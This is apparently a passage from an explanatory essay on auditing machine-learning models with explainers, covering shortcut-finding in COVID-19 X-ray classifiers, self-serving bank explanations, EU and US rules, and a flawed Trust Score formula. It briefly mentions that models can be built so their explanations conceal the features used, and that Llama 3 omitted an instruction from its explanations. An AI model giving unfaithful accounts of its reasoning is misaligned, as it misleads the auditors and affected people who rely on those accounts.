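In the example, 865 predictions receive no flag, and 10 of them rely on the shortcut. An unflagged prediction therefore has a 1.2% chance of relying on it, compared with the 5% the auditor would assume before seeing an explanation. This drop depends on the explainer detecting 80% of the affected predictions. If it flagged only 10% of them, the same as its false-alarm rate, the chance would stay at 5% and a clean explanation would give the auditor no information.

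Some explainers may barely distinguish networks that rely on a shortcut from networks that don't. In the X-ray and dog experiments by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, many heatmaps highlighted a planted hospital tag whether or not the network relied on it. It is also impossible to measure how often an explainer detects a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

A feature can also stay off the list because the list is short. Suppose a network scores reviews partly by writing style, and the style is spread across 100 words with a weight of 0.003 each. Together they move the score by 0.3, three times as much as one word with a weight of 0.1, but none of them would appear among the top ten. Features that determine how other features affect the prediction are also easy to miss, like the instruction that Llama 3 usually left out of its explanations.

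An auditor who finds nothing suspicious can report which features they tested, on which inputs, and how large an effect the tests could have detected, but these results don't show that the predictions are trustworthy.

### An audit of COVID-19 classifiers

During the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could recognize COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained such networks and investigated what they had learned. The X-rays with COVID-19 came from different collections than those without it, so a network could do well by recognizing the collection rather than the disease.

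The networks were almost perfect on held-out images from the same collections but much less accurate on images from other hospitals. Heatmaps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the images and the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers trained a second kind of network to make an X-ray resemble one from the opposite class, and this network also changed the letters.

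They then tested this suspicion by swapping the side markers between images with and without COVID-19. The classifier's output shifted, which confirmed that it was using the markers. The heatmaps alone could not have settled this, because they also highlighted the lungs and a reader could have dismissed the highlights elsewhere as noise.

The audit also showed a limit to testing on new data. A shortcut may work in the new hospital too, for example if that hospital also marks its images differently for COVID-19 patients, and the network would then pass the test for the wrong reason. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should examine a network with explainers before using it in hospitals, even if it does well on outside data. Their result supports using explainers to find possible shortcuts to test, but it does not show how often such an audit would miss a shortcut, particularly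 one the auditors had no reason to expect.

### Explanations from an interested party

DeGrave and colleagues ran the explainers themselves and had nothing to gain from a favorable result. A bank that explains why it rejected a customer, by contrast, has an incentive to choose an explanation that is hard to contest, because it knows the customer may use the explanation to challenge the decision. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls a situation adversarial if the person who supplies the explanation and the person who receives it have opposing interests, and cooperative if everyone involved wants to know how the model works, as when developers look for errors in their own system.

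Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank can do this without lying, because it can choose among many defensible explainers, settings and models. Four explainers gave clearly different results for the same prediction from the same income model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient.

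The bank also chooses the reference data with which SHAP compares the applicant. Suppose a credit score is 0.5 times the applicant's income, measured from 0 to 1, plus 0.3 for anyone who lives in district B. An applicant from district A has an income of 0.2. Across all applicants, the average income is 0.6 and half live in district B. Among applicants from district A, the average income is 0.4. The SHAP values, with averages in place of the missing features, are:

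| Reference data | Income | District |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.20 | 0.3 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.15 |
| Applicants from district A only | 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.4) = −0.10 | 0.3 × (0 − 0) = 0 |

Both rows are correct, but the second does not show that the applicant would have scored 0.3 more in district B. An explanation that does not state its reference data is therefore of little use to an auditor.

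Developers can also deliberately build models whose explanations conceal the features they use.

According to Bordt and colleagues, giving an outside examiner more access does not solve the problems with explanations. To check that an explanation is related to the model at all, the examiner must be able to run the model on inputs of her choice, but then she can test the model for discrimination directly, without the explanation. If she can also read the source code and the training data, she can rule out manipulation, but she still cannot prove that one reasonable explainer or reference dataset was the correct choice.

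This is a strong argument against treating a company's own explanation as evidence in its favor, but a weaker one against explainers in general. An independent auditor can fix the explainer, its settings and the reference data before seeing any results, which leaves the company little freedom beyond its choice of model. The ambiguity also shrinks once the auditor asks a precise question. There is no single correct list of the most important features, but there is a correct SHAP value for a given model, value function and reference dataset.

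Explanations can still be useful when an examiner can run the model, because direct tests require an idea of what to test. An examiner who suspects discrimination by sex or district can test for it immediately, but nobody would have thought to check a message header without some prompt. Bordt and colleagues accept that explainers can help developers find errors, and note that an examiner's own tests may resemble certain explainers. They consider it important that the examiner designs and runs the tests.

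Even a self-serving explanation can be useful, because others can check it. If a bank tells an applicant that it rejected them because of their income, a regulator can rerun the bank's model with a higher income and see whether the decision changes. If it does not, the bank has to account for its explanation. This protects applicants only if someone with access to the model runs such checks.

### What the rules ask for

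An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires in such cases. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's summary of its judgment in case C-203/22, whoever is responsible for the decision must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", not just hand over the algorithm, so that the customer can understand which personal data the system used and how.

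The word "actually" seems to require an explanation to be faithful to the model. A plausible list of reasons the model did not use would not meet this standard, however well the customer understood it. The Court does not prescribe an explainer, but suggests that it may be appropriate to tell customers how much different data would have changed the result. A company can work this out by running its model on altered data, without LIME or SHAP.

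The company would still have some choice about which changes to report. For each person in a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different sets of changes that would have reversed the decision. A bank could tell an applicant that a higher income would have reversed the decision and leave out that living in a different district would have done so too.

A company that cites trade secrets to avoid explaining must still give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. This partly answers the concern about conflicts of interest, because someone other than the company and the customer can examine the details.

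Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies if an organization bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organization for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The high-risk systems covered are those listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. The GDPR's rules focus on fully automated decisions, so Article 86 should matter most for decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system.

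Article 86 has formally been in force since August 2, 2026, because *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* sets that as the act's general start date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to December 2, 2027. Article 86 covers only systems in that class, so people probably cannot rely on it before then, although the texts do not state this explicitly.

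If a high-risk system was already on the market before the high-risk rules start, the amended act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterward. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A private lender that kept its present model unchanged might therefore not have to give an explanation under Article 86, but it would still have to follow the GDPR.

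American banking regulators have taken a looser approach. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, replaces guidance from 2011. It mentions "interpretability measures" only as one way, along with comparison to other models, to check that a model's design is sound when examining its underlying theory is less practical. It also recommends comparing a model's outputs with what later happened and monitoring the model in use. The guidance thus treats an explanation as one piece of evidence among several, which is consistent with the experimental results.

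The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. It warns of conflicts of interest between a model's developers and its validators. This addresses part of the problem that Bordt and colleagues describe, but only inside the bank, and the validators still work for an organization that wants to keep using its models.

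This guidance is not binding. The regulators write that they will not criticize a bank for departing from it, though they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary machine-learning models, such as a network that scores loan applications, but excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, also withdraws a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models and announces that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI. The legal duty to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision does not depend on this guidance.

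### A proposed certificate for explanations

If rules require faithful explanations, organizations will want a simple way to show that theirs qualify. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, proposed such a measure in August 2026. Their Trust Score is the average of two numbers. Robustness is high if the explanation barely changes after small random changes to the input. Fidelity is supposed to be high if the model relies on the features that the explainer ranks highest. To measure it, they replace the top k features with their average values and compute

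fidelity = 1 − |m(x) − m(x without the top k)| / |m(x)|

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They average the result over several values of k.

The fidelity formula gives higher scores to explainers that pick features the model does not use, which is the opposite of its purpose. Suppose a model outputs 0.8, and replacing the explainer's top feature lowers the output to 0.2. The explainer has found an important feature, but its fidelity is only 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25. If it had picked a feature the model does not use, the output would have stayed at 0.8 and the fidelity would have been 1, the maximum. An explainer that always returned the same irrelevant features with the same weights would also have perfect robustness, and so the highest possible Trust Score.

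The error changes which method scores higher. Ralinirina and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on models that predict the level of malnutrition in regions of Madagascar. For a neural network, replacing LIME's top three features changed the output by less than 2% on average, giving a fidelity of 0.984. They interpret this as a sign that the three features were important. Replacing SHAP's top three changed the output by about 16%, giving a lower fidelity of 0.839. The Trust Scores were 0.81 for LIME and 0.73 for SHAP. Correcting the direction of the fidelity measure, by subtracting each value from 1, gives Trust Scores of 0.43 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP.

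Correcting the formula would not make the score suitable for certification. Because the score is an average, a perfectly stable explanation that provides no information about the model would still score 0.5. In the study, SHAP similarly gave every feature of one model a weight of zero for some inputs. After the researchers made a technical adjustment to include these empty explanations, SHAP with that model had the highest robustness of any combination, at 0.978.

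The evidence is also thin. The dataset has 253 records, only three of which belong to the mildest malnutrition class, and the audit used 30. The researchers acknowledge that the data are limited and that combining stability and fidelity in one number loses nuance. They also make the useful observation that models with near-perfect test results can have uninformative explanations. But even a corrected and well-tested score would measure only the quality of the explanation. A faithful and stable explanation showing that the newsgroup classifier's prediction rested on the word "Posting" would deserve a high score, but the prediction would still be untrustworthy.
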